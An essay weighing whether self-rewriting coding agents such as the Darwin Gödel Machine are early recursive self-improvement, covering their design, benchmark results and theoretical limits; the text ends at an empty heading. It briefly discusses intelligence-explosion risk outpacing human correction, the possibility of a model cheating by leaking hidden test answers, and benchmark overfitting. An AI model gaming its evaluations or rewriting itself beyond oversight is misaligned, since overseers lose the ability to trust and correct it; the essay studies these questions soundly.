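# Whether self-rewriting agents are early evidence of recursive self-improvement

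## What self-rewriting agents are and what is disputed about them

A self-rewriting agent is a program built around a language model that edits its own code, prompts and tools, and whose edited version then makes further edits. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, mostly to do programming work. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, presented in 2025 by a team from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. Computer scientists use the term recursive self-improvement for a machine improving its own capacity to improve itself. The experiments bear on whether this is possible and how far it would go, which are questions much older than language models. It is fairly uncontroversial that the agents edit themselves and score better afterwards. The dispute is over whether this is a weak early form of recursive self-improvement or an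 automated search for better software around a model that never changes.

### Base model, scaffold and benchmark

The base model of an agent is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains it at great expense, and the training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. It does these things through a scaffold, which consists of the prompts containing its instructions, the tools it can call, any memory it has, and the control code that passes its output to the tools and returns the results. Some authors call the scaffold a "harness".

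The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent at time t as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Self-improvement can then mean changing θ, Σ, or both. The systems in this section change only Σ. Their base models are frozen, meaning that the weights stay constant throughout an experiment.

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, to tell whether a change to the scaffold helped. The two that matter here are SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its changes to the project's code pass tests it never sees. Most of the work below uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which human reviewers removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in several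 languages, including C++, Rust and Python.

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, for example, had two tools, a shell for running commands and a file editor. The editor could only display a whole file, create one, or overwrite one completely. To change a single line, the model had to write out the whole file again, and any mistake could damage correct code. During the run, an agent rewrote the editor's source code so that it could display a chosen range of lines. A descendant of that agent then replaced the overwrite command with one that replaces an exact piece of text and returns an error if that text is missing or occurs more than once.

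The base model did not change, but every later agent in that lineage had a better editor, which it used both to solve benchmark tasks and to make the next change to its own code. The main dispute is whether gains in an agent's ability to change its own code build on one another.

### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965. If a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and its successor could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". As Ren and colleagues point out, he offered no algorithm. He started from a machine that already outdoes its designers and did not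 explain how a weaker program might reach that point.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a formal design for a self-rewriting agent. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its initial code also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, after accounting for the computation it uses. The proof searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and candidate proofs. The machine executes a rewrite only if the searcher proves that doing so now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

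A machine that leaves its code as it is goes on searching, and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that the present rewrite is better than leaving the code as it is therefore has to take all those later rewrites into account. This is why Schmidhuber can claim that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources, and not just a local improvement.

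The drawback is that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. With limited time and memory, it would miss many more. Agents built on language models face a more mundane obstacle: no one knows how to prove in advance that a change will help, though one can try the change and see. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool that seems obviously useful to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the base model was trained, and a tool tuned to one setting may confuse the agent in another.

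### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to an agent instead of proving that they help. It runs each changed agent on a benchmark and keeps a branching record of the results, modeled on biological evolution. Zhang and colleagues' run on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $22,000.

A run begins with one agent, the one with the crude editor. Its base model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept this agent simple to leave room for visible improvement.

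**Choosing a parent.** All surviving agents go into an archive, and at each step the outer loop, the procedure that runs the experiment, draws parents from it at random with unequal odds. Take an agent that solves a fraction α of its benchmark tasks and already has n children that can edit code. Its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its probability of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply with the score around the 50% mark. The second falls as children accumulate. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are almost level. No agent's chance drops to zero, except that the loop leaves out any agent with a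 perfect score.

**Deciding what to change.** In the implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes the next feature, although in the main description of the algorithm the parent does this itself. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. Following a handwritten prompt, it proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not tied to any particular project, and describes it in a problem report like those in the benchmark. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could cheat by including the answers in its proposal. Zhang and colleagues say that they read through the logs and the modifications and found no sign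 of this.

**Making the change.** The parent then writes the feature into its own codebase, which it treats like any other project with an open problem report, and so produces a child agent. An improvement the parent inherited, such as the better editor, can help a second time at this step.

**Testing the child.** Running the full benchmark on every child would cost too much, so testing happens in stages. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140 to get a more reliable score.

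A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if its score is low. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run met that condition. The loop discards the rest, since a program that cannot edit code cannot produce children. Zhang and colleagues borrow this policy from research on open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing novel and useful things without a fixed final goal, where a mediocre design often leads to a good one. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored worse than its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. Over the whole run, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

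The agents cannot alter the base model's weights, the formula for choosing parents, the rules for keeping the archive, the benchmark, or the o1 prompt. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit of the present version. Python can express any computation, so an agent could in principle rewrite a training script and produce a new base model, but they did not attempt this because training one costs too much and would complicate the experiment. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar division. It treats the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes, and the model calls, code repositories and benchmark feedback as a resource specification. As long as that specification stays fixed and the agents' access to the resources is computable, a larger archive or a better improver does not enlarge the class of problems that the whole system can decide.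 This limit concerns computability, and a system can still become far faster and more useful within the same class.

### Related systems

Other self-improving systems differ in which parts are editable and which are fixed, but all of those in the table keep the base model frozen. The "task agent" solves the given tasks, and the "meta agent" proposes and makes changes to agents.

| System | What it may edit | What else stays fixed |
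|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | The improver, a short program that asks a model for better versions of a piece of code, including its own | The tasks that score an improver; the number of rounds |
| ADAS (2024) | Task agents | The meta agent that writes them |
| Gödel Agent (2024) | Its own code, both for solving tasks and for modifying itself | The tasks and their scoring |
| SICA (2025) | Its whole Python codebase | The benchmark; the choice of the best version so far as the next parent |
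| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own Python codebase | The benchmark; the diagnosis step; parent selection; archive upkeep |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own codebase | The benchmark; a parent-selection rule based on descendants' scores |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Task agent and meta agent together, including the step that decides what to change | The scoring; parent selection in the main experiments |

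*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest and simplest of these agents. It starts with an "improver" a few lines long, which takes a program and a scoring function, asks GPT-4 for several better versions of the program, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own source code to improve, and each new version rewrote itself to produce the next. An improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of ordinary tasks, so a rewrite scores higher if it is better at improving other programs. GPT-4 proposed versions that used well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that "this is not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself stays the same.

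The table includes ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) for contrast. Its meta agent writes one task agent after another and learns from their scores, but no task agent takes over the writing, so ADAS is not a self-rewriting agent in the sense used here. To test how much self-modification contributed to their results, Zhang and colleagues ran a control version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the starting agent made every edit, and described this as a replication of ADAS in their setting.

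The Gödel Agent and SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) each remove that division by using a single system to solve the tasks and modify itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys these methods, describes SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent to drop the distinction between the agent that edits and the agent it edits. Compared with these two, the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly adds the archive. SICA always builds on its best version so far, which saves effort but can leave the search stuck on a design that no single change improves.

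The two later systems each change a part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that is either fixed or governed by a questionable rule. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, keep the self-editing agents but change how parents are chosen. They found that an agent's own benchmark score does not reliably predict how good its descendants will be, so their rule uses the scores of all the agents descended from it. People still wrote this rule, and the agents cannot change it.

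*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the diagnosis step, a fixed procedure for deciding what to change, is a bottleneck. It also argues that the original design works only because solving its tasks and modifying itself are both programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result. A hyperagent therefore combines the task agent and the meta agent in one program and lets the meta agent rewrite any of it, including its own instructions. It may change more of itself than any other system in the table, but the paper states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

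Even the scoring has begun to change slightly. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves a reviewer agent alongside the coding agent. The reviewer gives an extra signal on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation, which still uses the benchmark.

### The two views and what hangs on them

On the early-loop view, these systems are a first, weak instance of recursive self-improvement, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, which is a programming task. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's public account of the work, broadly reflects this view and describes future steps such as scaling up the approach and letting it improve the training of the base model as well.

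On the bounded-search view, the same experiments show a search through possible scaffolds for one frozen model, scored on a fixed benchmark, and the gains run out as the search approaches the best that model can do on those tasks. Proponents can cite Zhang and colleagues, who invented the system and write that it is "inherently limited" by the underlying model.

The answer matters for how people should judge the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next until capability rises very fast. The main danger in that scenario is that developers and governments would have little time to test a system, notice a problem and correct it before a much more capable successor replaced it. If the early-loop view is right, the basic mechanism already runs, and at low cost. The SWE-bench experiment needed paid access to commercial models and a budget in the tens of thousands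 of dollars, so a policy of monitoring only very large training runs could miss such a loop. If the bounded-search view is right, the scores of self-rewriting agents are weak evidence for or against an explosion, and researchers should mainly track how much of the work of training new base models AI systems come to do.

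## The case that a working self-improvement loop already exists

The main proponents of the early-loop view are people who built the systems. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune designed the Darwin Gödel Machine, and three of the five were affiliated with Sakana AI, which promotes the same view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Changing an agent's scaffold means editing a codebase, which is a programming task.
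2. An agent that gets better at programming therefore gets better at changing itself.
3. The archive keeps useful changes, and later agents build on them.
4. Base models will go on improving, and the agents will improve with them.
5. Later versions could also rewrite the code that trains the base model, which would then stop being a fixed ceiling.

The experiments bear on the claims about programming and accumulation. The claims about better models and training code are forecasts.

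The argument draws on an analogy with science and technology, where a new instrument helps people make the next discovery. Zhang and colleagues want a system that speeds itself up in the same way. They complain that earlier automated searches produced better solutions without getting better at searching.

### Why better programming should mean better self-editing

Zhang and colleagues chose programming so that they would be measuring the same skill the agent needs to edit itself. They call this "a key assumption" of the work. It holds only if a higher benchmark score means that the agent is better at programming in general, and if that general ability carries over to its own code.

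Some of what the search found was clearly general, since the best agents also outscored the first agent on a benchmark they had never encountered. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, and did nearly as well as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

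A high score on SWE-bench is also more plausible evidence than a high score on Polyglot that an agent can edit its own code well. A SWE-bench task has almost the same form as adding a feature to the agent's own codebase, and it may require changes to several files. In a Polyglot task, the agent mostly writes a single file from scratch, often in a language its own code doesn't use.

SWE-bench illustrates the early-loop argument better than Polyglot does, because the same model both edited the agents and solved the benchmark tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the changes to the agents in both experiments, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. The Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while self-editing depends on how well it works with Claude. A scaffold that does better with o3-mini may do little better with Claude. When Claude solved the Polyglot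 tasks, the best agent scored 33.3% and the first agent 32.0%.

In the control run that tests the argument directly, the starting agent made every edit, and the run scored lower than the full system on both benchmarks.

### What the runs achieved

The main results appear below, along with SICA's. The SICA figures come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026).

| Experiment | Tasks scored | First agent | Best agent |
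|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 200 of 500 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 50 | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| The same Polyglot agents on the full benchmark | All 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SICA on SWE-bench Verified | A random subset | 17% | 53% |

Each Darwin Gödel Machine run lasted 80 iterations. The two teams used different tasks and setups, so SICA's higher final score does not show that it is the better system.

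The Polyglot gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Some drop is expected, because a search that keeps the best of many agents on a small set of tasks selects partly for agents that happen to suit those tasks. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, since the 200 tasks behind it also helped to rank the agents. Even so, the 16.5-point gain on the full Polyglot benchmark is large, more than doubling the first agent's score.

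The result also seems repeatable, at least on Polyglot, the cheaper benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment three times, and the best scores from each run averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The early-loop view probably gets its strongest support from comparing the evolved agent with agents that people designed. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the paper in April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent on SWE-bench Verified among those whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. It scored 51.0% with the same Claude model on the same 200 tasks, solving two more than the evolved agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored far higher than Aider, a popular open-source coding agent whose developer had tested it against that benchmark for over a year. Closed commercial agents still did better than the evolved agent on SWE-bench.

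An automated process started from a deliberately crude agent and roughly matched the best open human design for the same model. I think this is a stronger claim than the 30-point gain, which depends heavily on how crude the first agent was. But matching a human design doesn't show how far the process could go beyond what people already know how to build.

These results used old models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. Darzi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, a simple scaffold that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. It solved 57.4% of their held-out Polyglot tasks before any self-editing. The retry makes their test easier than the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where agents never saw the results of the official tests, but an absolute score of 38% clearly doesn't show what current agents can do. Darzi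 and colleagues also cite a 2026 successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose developers report 93.3% on Polyglot with the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### How the gains accumulated

Accumulation has the clearest experimental support of any part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues ran a version without an archive, in which the system always modified its latest agent that could still edit code. It reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench, and on Polyglot it ended at 14.0%, where it had started. One bad edit could hold back every later agent, because the system had no earlier branch to return to.

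Another version of the system kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, which the paper describes as a replication of SICA's approach in its setting. It scored 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, much better than the version without an archive but below the full system's 50.0% and 38.0%. In the full system's SWE-bench run, some agents became the starting point for a cluster of later improvements.

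This supports the claim that gains accumulate, but it doesn't show that they compound. Gains compound only if earlier changes make later ones better or easier to find. Suppose one edit gives the agent a better file viewer and another makes it retry failed tasks. The benchmark score can rise after each edit even if the viewer didn't help the agent write the retry code.

### What the agents changed

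Zhang and colleagues and Sakana AI describe these changes to the scaffold:

- the more precise file editor
- a check on whether a proposed fix is valid, with another attempt if it isn't
- several candidate solutions for one task, with a model choosing the best
- a history of earlier attempts, including why they failed, for use in later attempts

The validity check is a good example of the kind of change the agents made. The base model sometimes finished a task without changing anything, or changed only the project's tests, not the faulty code. An agent added a function that detects both cases. If a fix fails the check, the scaffold restores the original project and tries again with a note in the prompt about what went wrong, up to three attempts in all. The agent also wrote five tests for the new function.

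The same routine runs when the agent modifies its own code. If the agent submits an empty change, the check gives it another try, so this feature could help with self-editing in the way the early-loop argument requires.

The code also shows how a general idea can end up fitting the benchmark. The agent's first version of the function recognises test files mainly by checking whether their path begins with a top-level test folder. That works for Django and Sphinx, the two projects that supplied all of the first 60 evaluation tasks. It would miss most of the tests in Astropy, which keeps them in subfolders and appears only in the larger set of 200 tasks.

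Proponents of the early-loop view argue that an automated process found these features and put them to use without a person writing the code, so they don't see it as an objection that none of the features would surprise a software engineer. Zhang and colleagues later reported in *Hyperagents* that their newer agents also built tools for the improvement process itself, such as a record of which changes had helped.

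Some of the features do improve performance by using more computation. Producing several solutions and ranking them, for example, takes more model calls than producing one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task.

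### What a run costs

The full SWE-bench run cost an estimated $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each control run. Most of the money probably went on testing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. About 40 of the 80 new agents worked well enough to attempt all 60, so their evaluations cost around $14,000, not counting the larger evaluations of the best agents. Evaluating an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost only $5.

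This is a lot to pay for an agent that roughly equals one anyone can download, but it looks cheap next to the salaries of the expert teams behind leading commercial agents, which is the comparison Zhang and colleagues make. They also expect the cost to fall. They think the search needs so many trials because current models reason less well than expert engineers, so a better model should waste fewer trials.

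### Better models and training code

The forecast about better base models rests on the fact that the model in the loop both solves the benchmark tasks and writes the changes to the scaffold. A stronger model should do both better, and developers of self-rewriting agents get that improvement without training anything. Zhang and colleagues add that the scaffold their SWE-bench run produced also raised scores with other models, which suggests that switching models need not discard earlier work. None of this establishes that a stronger model would make the loop itself more powerful, because such a model might just start from a higher score and leave less for the scaffold to add.

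A more ambitious proposal is to rewrite training code, which Zhang and colleagues and Sakana AI both leave to future work. In one sense this is a small step, because a training script is a program and these agents already edit programs. If an edited script produced a better model, and that model then wrote the next edit, the base model would become part of the loop.

In practice, going from rewriting agents to training large models is a very large step because of the cost of testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine had to discard about half of its new agents, which is tolerable when a full trial costs a few hundred dollars but would be much harder to tolerate if every trial meant training a large model. Developers could test changes on small models first, but they would then need evidence that the improvements also hold at large scale. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that their method works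 under those conditions, and they do not claim to have.

### How strongly the proponents word their claims

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper repeatedly uses the word "self-accelerating", always to describe a possibility or a goal. Zhang and colleagues write of "the potential for self-accelerating progress" and conclude that the work brings such systems "one step closer". They leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains, and they call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development".

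Sakana AI makes bolder statements about the same experiments in its announcement. The paper assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, but the company presents this as a result: "improved performance on coding challenges means it has also gotten better at improving itself". The company also claims that these systems improve more as they receive more computation, and that self-modification "speeds up its own learning".

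The control run gives some support to the claim about speed, since the system with self-modification made more progress over the same number of iterations. But the acceleration that matters for an intelligence explosion is improvement that gets faster as a run goes on, and a higher final score doesn't establish that. Eighty iterations are also too few to show whether the gains would continue with much more computation, and the paper's caution on this point seems right to me.

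Researchers outside the two groups also use the term "recursive self-improvement". Darzi and colleagues, who tested a more efficient way to choose among proposed scaffold edits, put it in the title of their paper. They use it as a name for this kind of search and don't argue that the search will accelerate. This is evidence that the label has spread, but only weak evidence that independent researchers accept the forecasts that Zhang, Clune and their co-authors attach to it.

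*Hyperagents* gives the clearest statement of what the proponents think they have shown. In it, Zhang and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine "a practical instantiation of recursive self-improvement in coding domains". They describe self-accelerating improvement as the long-term motivation for the research but say their newer results do not establish it, noting that the range of tasks, the base models, the evaluation methods and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

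## The case that these systems are bounded search on benchmarks

The bounded-search view rests on the model and the benchmark staying fixed while the agent rewrites its scaffold. Let s(Σ) be the average share of benchmark tasks that an agent with frozen weights θ and scaffold Σ solves with a given budget per task. Across all possible scaffolds, s has a highest attainable value, which can't exceed 100%. The model and the benchmark determine that value, and the agent can't change it by editing its own code. On this view, a self-editing agent may find good scaffolds sooner than a fixed editor would, but both are searching for high values of the same function.

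A proponent of the early-loop view can accept all of this for a single run. But the weights change between runs because developers keep releasing better models. Also, nobody has measured how much better the best possible scaffold would be than the ones people use now.

### A starting point that left easy gains

Tests by Zhang and colleagues with other models suggest that much of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench came from starting with a crude agent. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 19.0% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the evolved scaffold, the two models scored 50.0% and 59.5%. The newer model showed no advantage until the scaffold improved, so the first agent's score probably reflects its poor tools more than either model's ability. OpenHands, which was already available at the start, was as good as the evolved agent.

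The main reply to this objection rests on the control run in which the starting agent made every edit. That run began with the same crude agent and had the same easy gains available, but its progress tapered off quickly. Easy gains alone therefore can't explain the full system's lead.

But the crude start also affects the control, whose editor had to work with the crude tools for the whole run while the full system's editors got better ones. The comparison shows that a better editor than the first agent helps, which nobody doubts. A tougher control would have a good human-designed agent make every edit, and neither of the paper's two main controls does this. If the full system started from a strong agent, a further ten-point gain would be much harder to dismiss than a thirty-point gain from the crude one.

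### Features that people had already invented

Most of the features the search found were already familiar to people who build scaffolds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the standard cycle of drafting, criticising and revising an answer to two systems from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. The evolved agents follow a very similar cycle when they retry a task with notes on why earlier attempts failed. The base model's training data may well have included descriptions of such techniques. If so, the search mostly drew published ideas out of the model and tested which ones raised the score.

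Chen and colleagues also caution against crediting gains from better search software to a model's own capacity for recursive improvement. They draw on related research in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best. Those studies found that success depends heavily on the surrounding software, for instance on whether it makes many shallow attempts or a few deep ones. A better search procedure can sometimes replace a larger model.

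Defenders of the early-loop view reply that most of a scaffold engineer's job is getting known ideas to work. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature, such as a finer-grained editing tool, could lead to very different scores. The search had to find a version that worked, and the result also helped models that the search had not used. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. This is a fair defence of the search as engineering, but it doesn't help much with the dispute, because an early self-improvement loop and an ordinary search would both find the well-known features first. The early-loop view would have better evidence if the search found a feature that human designers had not thought of and they then adopted it.

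In the same results, scores also depended heavily on the model. With one evolved scaffold, they ranged from 33.0% to 59.5% across three models, a spread of 26.5 points that is nearly as large as the gain from the whole run. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' own view of the base model as a limit. Closed commercial agents still scored higher than the evolved agent, but that lead is harder to interpret because they may have used stronger models.

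### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) that self-improving programs are decades old. He says real recursive self-improvement would need better training, better hardware and exhaustive testing in the real world.

One precedent is the system described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which starts from a small "seed" of designer-written code and builds models of itself and its surroundings. A prototype learned to take part in live dialogue by observing people. Its designers barred it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers did with the outer loop. Marvin Minsky, quoted in Yampolskiy (2015), had predicted that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid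 evolutionary process will begin". Instead, researchers mostly saw systems improve for a while and then stall, often at a disappointing level. Some came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

Proponents of the early-loop view can reply that the older programs had nothing comparable to a language model that reads and rewrites ordinary software. That is a good reason to think the new systems needn't fail as the old ones did, but it isn't evidence that they will keep improving.

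AI systems have begun to contribute to training and hardware, though people set the objective in both examples here. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, the stage that follows the long initial training. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. The resulting model placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while its external results were not, and changed its search in response. Google's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs and scores them automatically, found ways to simplify the circuits of AI chips.

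The replies to Bentley's objection are so far weakest on real-world testing. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not deploy their evolved agents in real development environments. Such testing also takes calendar time, which an agent can't shorten by writing code faster.

### Zenil's argument about self-training

The theoretical case begins with what happens when a model learns from its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with a model whose outputs follow a probability distribution Q. A successor R trains on those outputs by minimising the usual loss, the average of −log R(x), which equals

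H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term, the entropy of Q, doesn't depend on R. The second measures how far R departs from Q, and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Real training does worse than this because it uses a finite sample. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous generation, it loses a fraction 1/N of its diversity on average.

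Outside information changes this. Suppose each generation mixes in a share α of some correct distribution P, so that Q moves part of the way towards P. The fraction of the original gap that remains after many generations is the product of the factors (1 − α). If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap shrinks towards zero, even though the shares do too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on the accumulated correction. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Zenil for the claim that unbounded self-improvement needs either an "unvanishing stream of external signal" or a way of building explicit models. Zenil and colleagues now reject the requirement that the outside share stay above some minimum, which they consider too strong.

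A toy experiment shows the difference. A program had to identify a hidden rule that generates a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight known digits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it supplied the new digits itself, it ended with 53.8% accuracy on the rest of the sequence, about where it began. When the new digits came from the true rule, accuracy reached 99.0% if their positions were random and 100% if the program chose them. In all three conditions, the program's current guess fitted every digit it had accepted, so checking for internal consistency could not show which runs were learning.

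The argument assumes that a model trains on its own output and that nothing independent judges the result. Neither is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which trains no model and scores its agents on test suites they didn't write. Zenil and colleagues explicitly allow that a trusted benchmark, a proof checker or the rules of chess can supply that independent judgement. They say recursive self-improvement requires a system that builds explicit structures, such as programs, and tests them against independent evidence. A coding agent that rewrites software and runs tests arguably goes some way towards meeting that requirement.

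A fixed score still defines a bounded task, though the bound may lie far above human ability, as it did for programs that mastered chess and Go by playing themselves. Some researchers are also trying to relax that bound. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a better evaluator can replace the old one at set checkpoints.

### The computability results

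Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the original Gödel machine, told Der Spiegel (2026) that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power". Computability theory adds another limit, though a remote one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that self-editing with fixed resources doesn't enlarge the class of problems a system can decide, because a program that keeps rewriting itself by computable rules is still, as a whole, one program. No amount of self-editing would let it decide, for every possible program, whether that program eventually halts.

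The result applies to an agent that receives benchmark feedback, because the benchmark counts as one of the fixed resources. It also applies to nearly everything else. A trained model is a finite list of numbers that a program could contain, so training a better model doesn't by itself change the class. The progress from the first language models to current ones fits within the same class.

Chen and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, conclude that internal revision can't produce the qualitative jump assumed in stories of recursive self-improvement. That conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports. Good's argument requires machines that design better machines, but none of them has to solve an uncomputable problem. The current paper says it does not establish a ceiling on practical improvement.

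The paper's discussion of what an agent can conclude from passing tests is more useful to the bounded-search view. For example, one rule for labelling binary numbers gives a 1 if the last two digits differ and a 0 if they match, while another copies the third digit from the right. Both rules label 3, 5 and 6 as 0, 1 and 1, but they give different labels for 1. An agent tested only on 3, 5 and 6 can't tell which rule it has learned. Someone who knows enough in advance about the possible rules can choose tests that distinguish them, but no general procedure can work out such a set of tests from arbitrary programs.

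*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that no gatekeeper program can judge arbitrary changes to a system so that it accepts every one that improves the system and rejects every one that doesn't. The proof uses a proposed program whose behaviour depends on the gatekeeper's decision, so either decision is wrong. The result also holds for a randomised gatekeeper that is allowed a limited error rate.

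This impossibility assumes unlimited evaluation and an open-ended supply of proposals. If each test has a time limit and the set of proposals is known and finite, checking every proposal is guaranteed to work. A benchmark run with 80 new agents is close to this case. The guarantee covers only the score on those time-limited tests, and an agent may score better without being better at anything else. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need a perfect filter anyway, since it deliberately keeps some children that score worse than their parents.

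### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), a separate group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, propose a different limit in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They start from John von Neumann's view that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equals or superiors. They suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, and that crossing it takes introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate and evaluate one's own operation.

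Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain a description of its own code and compute with it. They construct a program that runs a copy of itself inside a simulated computer. This proves that introspective programs can exist, but not that current models lack the ability or that improvement stops without it. They call the threshold a hypothesis and describe their view that current models haven't crossed it as an assessment of the architecture. They limit the claim to complete, autonomous self-improvement. As evidence, they cite studies in which models that revise their own answers without outside feedback soon stop improving or get worse.

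How far this applies to a self-rewriting agent depends on which part is supposed to improve. The agent can already read and edit all the code in its scaffold. If the language model is supposed to improve too, the agent would need a usable description of the weights and the machinery that runs them, which it doesn't have. It can't predict how a new prompt will affect the model, so it has to make the change and test it on outside benchmarks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang count this dependence as a sign that the Darwin Gödel Machine falls short.

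The early-loop reply is that running an experiment is an adequate substitute for predicting its result. Engineers improve machines they can't fully simulate, and an intelligence explosion wouldn't require any system to understand itself completely. Experiments do take money and time, and the SWE-bench run spent both on many child agents that were then discarded. Better self-prediction would reduce both, but the paper doesn't show that it is necessary.

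### Bounded loops under human direction

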